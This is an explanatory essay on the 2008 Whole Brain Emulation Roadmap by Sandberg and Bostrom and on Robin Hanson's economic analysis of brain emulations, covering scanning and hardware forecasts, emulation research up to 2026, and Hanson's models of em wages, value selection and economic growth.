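# The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap and Robin Hanson's economics of brain emulation

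## How emulation economics and the 2008 roadmap drew on each other

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to make a software copy of a particular person's brain. Scientists would scan the brain finely enough to record its cells and the connections between them, build a computer model from the scan, and run it on a fast enough machine. If they got it right, the model would react to what it saw and heard much as the original person would, so people could talk to it or offer it a job. No one has done this with a human brain.

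*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes what researchers would have to learn and build to emulate a human brain in software. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has been asking since 1994 what would happen to work and society if they succeeded. He calls the emulated people "ems", short for emulations, though he called them "uploads" in his first essay on the subject.

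Hanson was writing about the economics of emulation before the 2008 roadmap, although his book on the subject, *The Age of Em*, did not come out until 2016. Sandberg and Bostrom cited his earlier work as one reason to take emulation seriously, and he could then cite their report as a detailed technical reference.

### Moving a program without understanding it

Hanson explains brain emulation to outsiders by comparing it to moving a program from an old computer to a new one. You could watch the program, guess at its rules and write a new program that behaves the same way. Or you could write an emulator, which is software that makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the original program on it. Whoever writes the emulator doesn't need to know how the program works, as Hanson told John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview for Scientific American. In brain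 emulation, the biology is the old computer. An engineer would need to know how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, but not why billions of them wired together can produce a sense of humour.

The comparison makes emulation look a little easier than it is, because someone who ports an old video game can usually look up how the old chip behaves, and no such documentation exists for neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation requires some understanding of brain function. Researchers need theories to tell them which details in a scan matter, and they must know enough about how whole brains behave to notice when a model has gone wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom claim that this falls far short of explaining intelligence.

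They also separate emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal chain of cause and effect behind them. A footnote gives the strict version. Take a system with a state x at each time t, inputs I and outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

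Brains would probably fail that test however good the engineering was. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny error in the starting state grows until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the noise already in the brain. Under this standard, an emulation of a person has to say something that person might have said, but not exactly what they would have said.

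For an economist, the blunter test is whether an emulation can do a job. Sandberg and Bostrom include this in their ranking of success criteria as a "social role-fit emulation", one able to perform all the tasks of some normally human job. But they put it in a top tier alongside consciousness and personal identity, describe that tier as poorly understood and hard to measure, and mainly examine the levels below it, up to a model recognisable as one individual's brain. They leave open whether such a model would also have the job skills. Hanson's analysis starts just past this point, with emulations that can do the jobs.

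A copy of a person that can hold a job matters so much because firms can build more machines whenever doing so is profitable, but they cannot build more skilled people. A contract lawyer, for example, takes decades to raise and train. If she were software, her employer could duplicate her with her training and memories intact. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, observed that such copies would be ready for work at once, so their numbers could grow as fast as factories could make the hardware and someone would pay for it. His conclusions about falling wages and changing values start from the idea that labour would become a manufactured good.

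### The 1994 premise

Hanson published the essay in the magazine *Extropy* after nine years in artificial intelligence research. Its title contains its main assumption. He supposed that designing an intelligent system from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt, but that computers would keep getting faster anyway. Eventually, computers would have roughly the computing power of a brain, but no one would know how to program them to think.

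Meanwhile, neuroscientists might learn to identify brain units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) and to predict how each one's internal state changes as it interacts with its neighbours. Hanson thought a "good enough" model of this kind had to exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and brain states survive small disturbances, though the model might be hard to find. Someone who had such models, and could take a brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections, could assemble a working whole without knowing how it was organised. He again compared this to porting software. A programmer can move a program without understanding how it works, but has to know the programming language.

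Hanson's argument assumes that emulations arrive before human-level AI. That would make them the first software able to replace people in every kind of work, and human ability would stay scarce until they arrived. Hanson reasoned that without human-level AI, most wealth would still consist of people's capacity to work, however many clever tools they had. Owning loyal human-level AIs, however, would be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, and there would be hardly any point in working. If AI came first, an emulated lawyer would enter a market that no longer needed lawyers. Hanson presented the assumption as his impression and noted that many AI researchers disagreed with it.

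Hanson's essay contains almost nothing on how to scan a brain. A footnote cites a 1989 report by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, on the near-term feasibility of the idea, and a novel for a fictional treatment. Hanson gave one sentence of physical reasoning for the existence of good local models. In the later roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom treat whether a suitable level of detail exists as an open scientific question. They put it first on their list of uncertainties because a negative answer could make the whole project unworkable.

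Sandberg and Bostrom list the same Merkle report among their references. In 1994 Hanson acknowledged Merkle, among others, for earlier discussions, and Merkle later took part in the workshop behind the roadmap. The roadmap also takes its standard of "falsifiable design" from Nick Szabo, who commented on drafts of Hanson's essay. Under this standard, anyone proposing an untested technology should list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would check them.

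In a circle that small, a resemblance between two texts is poor evidence that one came from the other. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis that emulation needs little understanding of the whole brain is very close to Hanson's premise, but they do not cite him for it. They present it as ordinary practice in computational neuroscience, and they may have got it from there, from Merkle or from Hanson. The name also has a separate history. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who also attended the workshop, has written that he coined "whole brain emulation" in early 2000, on a mailing list about mind uploading, to clear up confusion over the older term. *brain emulation*, an online index of book excerpts, reproduces the passage.

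### From the workshop to the book

The institute held its workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007 because, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007) page, the implications of successful emulation were potentially very large. Invited experts in fields such as computational neuroscience, brain scanning and computing discussed what would have to happen before emulation became feasible. Sandberg and Bostrom list Hanson, an economist, among the participants, although the organisers had deliberately left out social and economic effects, along with ethics and the philosophy of mind. They thought those discussions would go better once people understood the brain more fully, and expected to hold them at later workshops.

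The roadmap grew out of a white paper that circulated among the meeting's participants, who suggested additions before, during and after it. Hanson may well have suggested some of them, but Sandberg and Bostrom thank him in a list with a dozen others and do not attribute any particular passage to him.

The roadmap's citations are firmer evidence that it drew on Hanson. Its introduction gives several reasons for studying emulation: its value to research, its economic effects, the prospect of backup copies for individuals, and its bearing on philosophical problems about mind and identity. For the economic reason, the roadmap cites Hanson's 1994 essay and his 2008 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, and adds that even improbable events of such magnitude deserve investigation. Hanson's work is therefore one part of the stated case for the report, though the citations don't show that he was the cause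 of the workshop.

Sandberg and Bostrom cite Hanson again, this time four of his works, when they ask when emulation might look promising enough for major investors to fund it. In 1994 Hanson had predicted that money would start to flow once uploads could be profitable. The roadmap considers an earlier stage, when investors might fund the research in the hope of that profit, and what their money could achieve. If the bottleneck were scanning capacity or computing power, extra funds could expand the facilities fairly easily. If it were a lack of neuroscientific understanding, money would help much less. Investors who arrived after others had solved the basic problems would mostly be scaling up small demonstrations that already worked. A firm with no solid prospect of owning what it developed would be unlikely to start. The economics gave Sandberg and Bostrom a variable for their forecast,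 although they put no number on it.

One of the four works was not yet in print when Sandberg and Bostrom cited it, with the date 2008, as part of a volume called *Tomorrow's People*. It came out the following year as Hanson (2009), *The economics of brain emulations*, in the volume, now retitled *Unnatural Selection*. The Future of Humanity Institute listed it among its own publications for December 2008 as Hanson (2008), *Economics of brain emulation*, and Hanson was later a research associate there, so the two sides were hardly strangers. In the chapter's abstract, he complains that technologists can foresee particular inventions in some detail but then rely on "amateur intuitions about the social world" to predict the effects, and so have trouble telling which inventions will matter most. The complaint reads almost like a reply to the workshop's agenda, though the abstract doesn't mention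 the workshop.

When the roadmap came out, Hanson called it a "major milestone" on his blog and described it as a detailed summary of the state of the art on what he considered the most likely route to artificial intelligence. The post shows that he admired the report and knew it from the start, but not that it changed his economics, whose central argument was by then fourteen years old.

*The Age of Em* followed in hardback on 1 June 2016. A revised paperback, published on 5 June 2018, added four new sections, 18 percent more text and 42 percent more citations. The book's bibliography includes the roadmap, as the excerpts in *brain emulation* confirm, and a 2014 working paper in which Sandberg modelled how emulation might develop. So the influence also ran from Oxford back to Hanson, but the bibliography does not show which of the book's claims rely on the report. In his opening survey of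 earlier writing on ems, Hanson cites his own papers and a 2014 book by Bostrom, but not the roadmap.

The book's technical premises also don't show by themselves that it drew on the roadmap. Hanson says that emulation requires cheap computers, sufficiently detailed brain scans and good models of each type of brain cell. Sandberg and Bostrom organise their report around scanning, turning scans into models, and running those models, which is close to the same list. But all of Hanson's requirements already appear in his 1994 essay, 14 years before the roadmap.

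Sandberg does not seem to have regarded the book as an extension of the roadmap. In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he predicted that it would become a classic, but thought Hanson had "spent too little effort bolstering the plausibility" of emulation. He believed a fairly strong case was available, but that Hanson was more interested in working out the consequences. He credited Hanson's "original paper" with the argument that a future of emulations should be easier to analyse than one full of AI designed from scratch.

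## What the roadmap says about emulation, and what Hanson used

The first of the roadmap's three stages is scanning, and Sandberg and Bostrom mainly consider methods that destroy the brain. Technicians would freeze the brain or preserve it with chemicals, cut it into small pieces, and image each one with a microscope. The workshop participants broadly agreed on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow nerve fibres that can be less than 50 nanometres across.

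To translate the scan into a model, software first has to correct for distorted or missing slices. It then has to trace each fibre from one slice to the next, find the synapses, where one neuron passes signals to another, and work out each cell's type and each synapse's strength. Adding equations for each type of cell turns this inventory into a model that can run. The last stage, simulation, needs a computer with enough memory to hold the state of the brain, enough processing power to update it, and fast links between its processors. The emulation also needs a body and surroundings, real or virtual, but these add little to the computing power required.

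Hanson's requirements for computers and scans match two of these stages, but his third, good cell models, is only part of translation. An engineer can use a good model of one type of neuron to predict how such neurons generally behave, but not to find the strength of a particular synapse in a particular person's brain. An emulation needs trillions of these values to keep that person's memories. Sandberg and Bostrom list getting them from a scan among their main uncertainties, because electron microscopes show the shapes of cells well and their chemistry badly. Hanson can say that a scan lacking this information isn't "sufficiently detailed", but then much of the difficulty is in getting a scan that is.

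### Scale separation and opaque ems

The roadmap also lists its assumptions, including that a computer can calculate whatever brain activity matters to behaviour and that scientists can understand the brain's smallest relevant parts well enough to model them. The most important assumption is scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, a modeller can replace what happens with a summary without changing how the brain behaves.

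Someone emulating an old computer chip can track its ones and zeros and ignore the electric currents underneath. This doesn't work for turbulent fluids, because small eddies keep changing the large ones, so nobody can predict the large flow without simulating the small. Sandberg and Bostrom leave open which of the two the brain resembles. They note that stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change an animal's decision about what it has sensed, so small disturbances do sometimes grow. Even so, an emulation might be able to ignore detail below some level inside the cell. At the synapse, for instance, a simple rule for signal strength might replace the detailed chemistry.

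The roadmap discusses how much detail an emulation might need using a scale of 11 levels, adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop. A level 4 model records which neurons connect and when each one fires. Level 5 adds the voltages, currents and ion channels in each small compartment of a cell, and level 6 adds the concentrations of the chemicals that cells use as fuel and as signals. An informal poll of the participants pointed to levels 4 to 6. Two people were more optimistic, and two others thought the first emulations might need some elements from level 8 or 9, which track the states and positions of protein complexes. The roadmap names only 13 participants, so the poll reflects the views of a small group of interested people. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual, and level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture everything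 the brain computes.

For Hanson, the level of the cut-off matters as much as its existence. His 1994 argument from ordinary physics gives some reason to expect that a good enough model exists, but doesn't show how detailed it must be. The level of detail determines the cost of running an em, and an em that costs more to run than a lawyer costs to hire won't replace lawyers.

The roadmap's claim that emulation needs little understanding of the whole brain is relevant to a different part of Hanson's book. He assumes that people will be able to copy ems and run them at different speeds, but that ems will be too opaque to usefully merge, split or redesign. People can copy a file or run it on a faster machine without understanding its contents, but they would need to understand a mind to redesign it.

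But the roadmap's claim is about what engineers need to know before they build the first emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom expect understanding to improve afterwards, since an emulation would be an ideal test bed for neuroscience. Researchers could record every cell in it at once and repeat an experiment from exactly the same starting state. Hanson must also assume that brains stay hard to redesign even under those conditions, which the roadmap doesn't claim.

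Hanson's analysis relies less on philosophy. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation good enough to do a job doesn't depend on any strong metaphysical assumptions.

### What the hardware dates cover

For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power emulating a human brain would take and when $1 million would buy it. At level 6, for instance, they assumed 10¹⁶ compartments with 100 chemicals in each. Each chemical's quantity in each compartment is updated 10,000 times a second, and each update takes about 1,000 operations, which comes to 10²⁵ operations per second. To estimate the dates, they extended two historical trends in processing power per dollar, which grew tenfold about every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary commercial computers.

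| Level of emulation | Operations per second | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5: electrical activity within cells | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6: cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

A $1 billion project could subtract about 11 years from the supercomputer dates and 19 from the commodity ones. The roadmap's rough conclusion is that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is enough. On the commodity trend, only the billion-dollar project would meet that date, and it would barely do so.

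Hanson's slides for his talks on the book reproduce these figures and are some of the clearest evidence that he used the report. The slides show only the supercomputer column, so his audience saw 2033 for level 5 but not 2068. The omitted dates are 23 to 43 years later than the ones he showed.

Both columns cover only computing. In 2033, someone who already had a complete scan and a working model could afford a machine to run it. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that the technologies specific to emulation, such as reading a cell's function from its image, were the hardest to forecast because few people worked on them and commercial demand was low.

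The earliest date in the table has now passed. Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), an essay by the physician who led a recent survey of the field, estimates that a human-scale simulation with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI. A budget of $1 million would cover only $50 per GPU. The supercomputer trend was therefore at least seven years too optimistic for level 4, but the commodity date of 2042 could still be right.

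Hanson's 1994 essay had assumed a much smaller computer, running 10¹⁵ instructions per second. This was an ordinary figure for the time; in 1989 Ralph Merkle had calculated 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second from the energy that brain signals use. Instructions and operations aren't quite the same unit, but the difference is small compared with the gaps in the table. On the roadmap's scale, 10¹⁵ is enough for level 3, which averages the activity of whole groups of neurons and so, if Fiala was right, would lose the individual person. Level 5 needs ten million times as much, which delays the date by 25 years on the faster trend and 45 on the slower one.

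Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, later tried to combine all the requirements into one forecast. He generated 100,000 random futures, each with its own required level of detail, budget, hardware trend, and dates when scanning and neuroscience would be ready. Emulation arrived in a future once the last requirement was met. Among the futures in which it arrived, half had it by 2064 and only 2.4 percent had it before 2040. Computing was the last requirement met in 56 percent of them and neuroscience in 35 percent. When he used a different set of historical computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51 percent and computing in 32 percent.

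He warned that the results mostly combined his own guesses, and they are now 12 years old. A more durable point is that which requirement for emulation is met last affects how abruptly the economy changes. If it is computing power, the first em is expensive and people have already watched emulated animals improve for years. If it is neuroscience, computers may be so cheap by then that a company could run thousands of ems at once.

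### What a faster or slower em costs

The roadmap says little about speed. Its dates for when sufficient hardware will be available are for emulations that run as fast as a human brain. If computing power is the bottleneck, Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run more slowly than a brain, which would make it hard for the emulations to deal with the physical world in real time.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson treats speed as something an employer can buy. He assumes that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. If a machine can run one em at human speed, ten ems can take turns on it, each running at a tenth of human speed for a tenth of the cost. Running an em faster than a human requires spreading the work of its brain over more processors. Sandberg makes the same assumption in a footnote to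 his 2014 paper, but adds elsewhere that top speed depends on how far a brain's work can be divided up.

The distance between processors is one obstacle. A signal takes about a millisecond to cross the brain on its fastest fibres, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that the processors running a human-speed em must be within 300 kilometres of each other. By the same arithmetic, the limit is 300 metres for a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, and 30 centimetres for an em running at a million times human speed. The cost of packing that much hardware into so small a space, and cooling it, might well rise faster than the em's speed.

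At the slow end the obstacle is memory. In 2015, while finishing the book, Hanson asked the research group AI Impacts for estimates of the brain's memory and computing capacity, so that he could work out how slow the slowest ems would be. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, sets out his reasoning. An em at half speed needs half the processing but just as much memory, because its brain holds the same contents. In symbols:

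cost = P × s + M

Here s is the em's speed relative to a human, P is the cost of processing at human speed, and M is the cost of memory. When processing makes up most of the cost, halving the speed nearly halves the total. At s = M/P, where the two costs are equal, halving the speed saves only a quarter of the total, and below that speed the savings soon become too small to be worthwhile.

Using prices at the time, Hanson estimated that this point was between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At that middle speed, an em that had been running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

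Hanson assumed that the prices of memory and processing would keep falling at similar rates, as they roughly had in the past. His formula is sensible, but its result varies widely depending on how the two rates compare. In the roadmap, memory per dollar grows tenfold every 4.8 years, which is slower than one of its processing trends and faster than the other. At level 5, when processing costs $1 million, the formula gives a slowest speed of about a thousandth of human speed on the supercomputer trend and about a ten-billionth on the commodity trend. At level 4 on the supercomputer trend, memory and processing both reach $1 million in 2019, so there would be little reason to run an em much below human speed.

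In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 GPUs. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, which Schons attributes mainly to chips waiting for messages from other chips. Buying more processors alone wouldn't have solved that. A very slow em could avoid the problem, and could even sit in cheap storage most of the time, so Hanson's proportional rule is probably more reliable for slow ems than for fast ones.

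### Brain maps and working models in 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough update on the roadmap. It uses Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation and reviews progress in five species, from a worm to humans. It estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Scanning has advanced a great deal. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, and called it the largest brain map to date. Google Research made the map with the Janelia research campus in Virginia and others. It covers 166,700 neurons, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, published by UKRI, Britain's public research funder. A human brain has about 500,000 times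 as many neurons.

Researchers have imaged only fragments of mammal brains at this level of detail. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, and people have checked only a small fraction of them for tracing errors. In a similar piece of human cortex, Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully checked neurons out of roughly 16,000. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Schons calculates that mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require lowering that cost to one cent. He credits a Google AI tracing tool with cutting the human checking by a factor of about 80.

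Working models are further behind. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built one from the wiring of an entire female fly brain. When the researchers sent a sugar signal into its taste neurons, the neurons for feeding became active, which agreed reasonably well with recordings from real flies. But most of the model's neurons were silent during the test, and it didn't fly, court or learn.

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, demonstrated a model of 139,255 fly neurons connected to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the simulated fly walking, turning and grooming its antennae. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, which puts the model at about level 4. The connections never change, so the fly can't form memories. The roadmap's milestone for emulating an insect or a snail includes learning, and the roadmap suggests training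 the animal before the scan to see whether the emulation remembers. Eon's fly would fail that test, and an em that failed it couldn't do most jobs for more than a few minutes.

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but a modeller also needs to know how strongly and how quickly each one responds. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring this from structure an unsolved problem. The alternative is to record neurons in a living animal and adjust the model until it matches the recordings, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings of the worm *C. elegans* capture about half of its roughly 300 neurons, even though scientists published its wiring in 1986.

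The most promising attempt combines both kinds of data. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish while it performed tasks, then scanned the same fish's brain. If researchers can learn from such animals how a brain's structure predicts its function, they might apply what they learn to brains too large to record. Emulating a human brain would require this approach, because recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will probably remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

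In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for large scanning facilities were most likely to hold emulation back. But according to the 2025 survey, models lack data above all, and the hardware limits for mammal brains are memory and the links between chips. A single current GPU can calculate fast enough to run a simple model of a mouse brain but doesn't have enough memory to hold it.

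Schons thinks a convincing emulation of a fly or young zebrafish is three to eight years away. If that succeeds, he suggests a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. A generic emulation might be able to learn contract law from scratch, but the employer in Hanson's example wanted to copy a lawyer who already knew it.

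## Hanson's case for low wages, rapid growth and a society of copies

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagined a lawyer deciding whether to allow a copy of herself that someone else had offered to pay for. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with her skills but none of her possessions. To isolate the economics, he assumed that she didn't care either way whether there were more people like her. She might then agree as long as she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which would depend on whether it could earn some minimum income. If wages were well above that minimum, the copy could borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

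Suppose, to use made-up figures, that contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year, an em's hardware, energy and cooling cost $10,000 a year to rent, and this lawyer would consider life worth living on $15,000. She agrees to the first copy and, for the same reason, to the thousandth. The copies compete for the same work, so pay falls, and she keeps agreeing until it reaches $15,000. If a second lawyer would settle for $12,000, his copies undercut hers. Even if nine lawyers in ten refused to be copied because they found the idea repugnant, wages would still fall, and the nine would lose their jobs to copies of the tenth.

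The argument requires only a few willing people, which Hanson defines in a footnote as enough that they can't conspire to keep their wages high. If all the willing lawyers were copies of one woman, they could agree to limit their numbers and charge more, much as a software company charges more than it costs to copy a program. Hanson expected some families of copies to try this, partly to recover the cost of their training. In *The Age of Em*, he expects competition to bring almost all wages within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds. He calls these subsistence wages, but "poor" ems need not be hungry, ill or in pain, since simulated comforts are cheap.

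### Who gets copied

Most people alive today wouldn't accept such a life, and Hanson agrees that wages wouldn't fall that far if typical values stayed the same. But he expects the typical em to have different values, because copies inherit their originals' attitudes as well as their skills. Each round of copying therefore raises the share of people who value life even when it is hard.

Something similar could happen to ordinary humans, but slowly. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who averaged nine children per family for a century. But human generations are long, and society changes faster than selection can act. Ems could multiply much faster and would pass on their values far more reliably than parents do. Lenders would speed up this selection by looking for capable people with extreme or flexible values, because such people would be the most likely to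 repay.

Hanson expected selection to favour ems whose choices, including those about training and rest, earned their lineage the highest long-term return. These ems would give up luxuries that did nothing for their productivity. An em who made copies just because she enjoyed having them would have many descendants for a while, but they would lose out to a lineage that made copies only when doing so was profitable.

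Copies would also think differently about death. Suppose a new copy would have a small chance of earning a great deal, but would otherwise run out of money and lose its hardware. Someone who sees that loss as dying will decline to make the copy, while someone who sees it as like forgetting a party after drinking too much will accept, and Hanson expects the second attitude to spread. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that if docile minds turned out to be the most productive, trillions of copies of a few very docile people might do most of the work.

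### How people without jobs could get rich

Human workers would have to compete with ems at the same low wages. Since ems could live on much less than the price of human food and shelter, most people could no longer support themselves by working. But the economy as a whole would grow, because the number of workers would rise much faster than pay per worker fell. The owners of land, buildings and companies would receive much of the gains. If ems borrowed to pay for their hardware, their repayments would also go to investors.

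Hanson concluded that ordinary people could stop working and still get richer, provided they owned a reasonable mix of assets beforehand. People whose only asset was their ability to work would fare badly. He suggested that they might exchange shares of their future wages for mutual funds, and that politicians who felt they had to act should tax uploads and copies and give the money to those who lost out. He noted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

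In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a 2012 talk, Hanson compared humans in a world of emulations to today's retirees. Retirees no longer produce much, but nobody kills them for their savings. Everyone else relies on the laws and institutions that protect retirees. In the book, he expects humans' share of total wealth to shrink while their absolute wealth grows quickly.

### A model of growth

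How quickly depends on how fast the economy grows. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adapts a standard growth model to include machines that can replace workers. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) lists that paper as September 1998, a decade before the roadmap, though later writers often date it to 2001. The model's equations treat AI programs and uploads alike, so the results don't require anyone to scan a brain and give no reason to expect ems rather than AI.

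The model starts with an equation for output, Y:

Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ

A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how much each input matters. If α is 0.25, for example, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.25 percent. To keep his estimate conservative, Hanson chose exponents that add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 percent. Many growth models assume that output would double.

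In Hanson's model, labour consists of humans plus any machines that can replace them. At first such machines would cost more than they could earn, so nobody builds any. Humans do all the work that computers can't, and their wages rise with output per person, as they have for the past few centuries. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until wages are no higher than the cost of renting a computer that can replace a worker. After that, wages fall as fast as computer prices do. The model therefore fits a long history of machines raising wages, while predicting that wages will eventually collapse.

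In steady growth, output rises each year at the rate

g = (a + αh − γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a, h and p are the growth rates of technology, the human population and computer prices. Falling prices make p negative, so they add to growth. The terms on top are the outside sources of growth. The bottom captures reinvestment, as extra output pays for more capital and computers, which produce more output.

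Hanson set α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with technology improving by 1 percent a year, population growing by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halving every two years, which is a continuous rate of −34.7 percent. Before machines replace workers, this gives

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 percent

and output doubles every 16 years. When machines take over, labour becomes something that factories produce and that gets cheaper along with computers. Its 0.25 moves from α to γ, so α becomes 0 and γ becomes 0.27:

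(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 percent

Output now doubles about every 18 months. A shareholding that kept pace with it would be worth 90 times as much after ten years.

Most of the jump in growth comes from falling computer prices. The numerator grows about fivefold, and falling computer prices account for nine-tenths of the new total. The denominator roughly halves. If computer prices stopped falling, the same formula would give growth of only 2.9 percent before the change and 4.3 percent after it. With Hanson's cautious exponents, manufacturing workers leads to very fast growth only if those workers keep getting cheaper.

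The result is sensitive to the exponents too. When Hanson raised all three by 20 percent, and slowed the growth of general technology so that economic growth before the change stayed the same, output doubled in under six months. If some customers insisted on being served by a human, and such jobs kept an exponent of 0.05, output would double in 27 months and human wages would keep rising with it.

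In the simple model, all jobs become open to machines at the same time. Hanson also modeled machines taking over one type of job after another, starting with those where humans have the smallest advantage. If that advantage is three times greater for a job three-quarters of the way up the scale than for one a quarter of the way up, machines could go from a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years. This assumes that computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year. Ems might take over faster. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson compares machines to a rising sea and the jobs they can't yet do to dry land. An em would be about as good as a human at most things, so the land would be a wide plateau, and a small further fall in costs would flood nearly all of it.

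### From 18 months to a few weeks

In *The Age of Em* the economy doubles every few weeks. Hanson bases this much faster figure on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass and how much growth sped up in the past. He doesn't rely on ems thinking quickly, which he says should add little to growth.

Hanson (2015) argues in *Brain Emulation Economies* that the supply of skilled people limits output today, because giving the same workers more machines brings smaller and smaller gains. If factories can also make the workers, labour and machines grow together, and the economy can double about as fast as factories can copy themselves.

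Recent estimates of that speed are slower than the book's. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays from 2026, uses data on what American industries buy from each other to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself. With current production methods, this would take about a year, or about two years if people consume a moderate share of the output. A later essay in the series reduces the minimum to four to eight months by allowing cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and methods that use more labour. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also estimate that robot factories using current technology could copy themselves in about a year, and expect copying times of days or weeks only from nanotechnology. Doubling every few weeks therefore probably requires both ems and much better manufacturing.

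The argument from history comes from Hanson's paper on growth modes, which he revised in May 2000. In that version he fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years and found three eras of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. If another era follows with a speed-up as large as one of the earlier ones, its growth rate can be estimated with simple arithmetic.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up |
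|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 225,000 years | |
| Farming | about 910 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| Next era, if the smaller speed-up repeats | about three months | about 60 times |
| Next era, if the larger speed-up repeats | about three weeks | about 250 times |

The book's "few weeks" matches only the larger speed-up. In the revised paper, Hanson calculated an even shorter time, 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, because his preferred curve put the industrial era's true doubling time at 6.3 years. He thought the world was still partway through a slow transition to that rate, and that the new mode would become dominant around 2020. He also seems to have used the 6.3-year figure in the IEEE Spectrum article, which gives a 15-year doubling time and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times but predicts a doubling in "a week to a month". A 15-year doubling time would give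 a range of three weeks to three months.

World output would have to grow by almost 12 percent a year to double in 6.3 years. It grew by roughly 3 percent in 2025, and at that rate doubling takes more than 20 years, so even doubling in 15 years now looks a little fast.

That growth rate also falls short of one of Hanson's forecasts. In the machine-intelligence paper, he reported a median projection, from the same historical trends, that the world economy would shift around 2025 to doubling every one or two years, which requires growth of at least 41 percent a year. He attached large uncertainties to the date. A wider forecast he made in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message of June 1998, could still come true, because it allowed 50 years for a shift to a doubling time of between one month and four years.

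Hanson had reason to trust his dates less than his growth rates. When he refitted the curve using only data up to 1900, the industrial doubling time hardly changed, but the date of the transition moved from 2020 to 2060. Two speed-ups are also a very small sample, and one was four times the size of the other. More recently, in a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he placed the transition only "sometime in the next few centuries", after which the economy may double every few months or faster.

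### Clans, spurs and fast cities

Hanson derives much of his account of em society from the economics of training. A firm could train a few ems and copy the best one. Every employer would want the best, so most of the work would go to copies of very few people. In 1994 Hanson thought the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs if they had a long head start. In *The Age of Em*, most wages go to 1,000 clans, each made up of all the copies of one original human.

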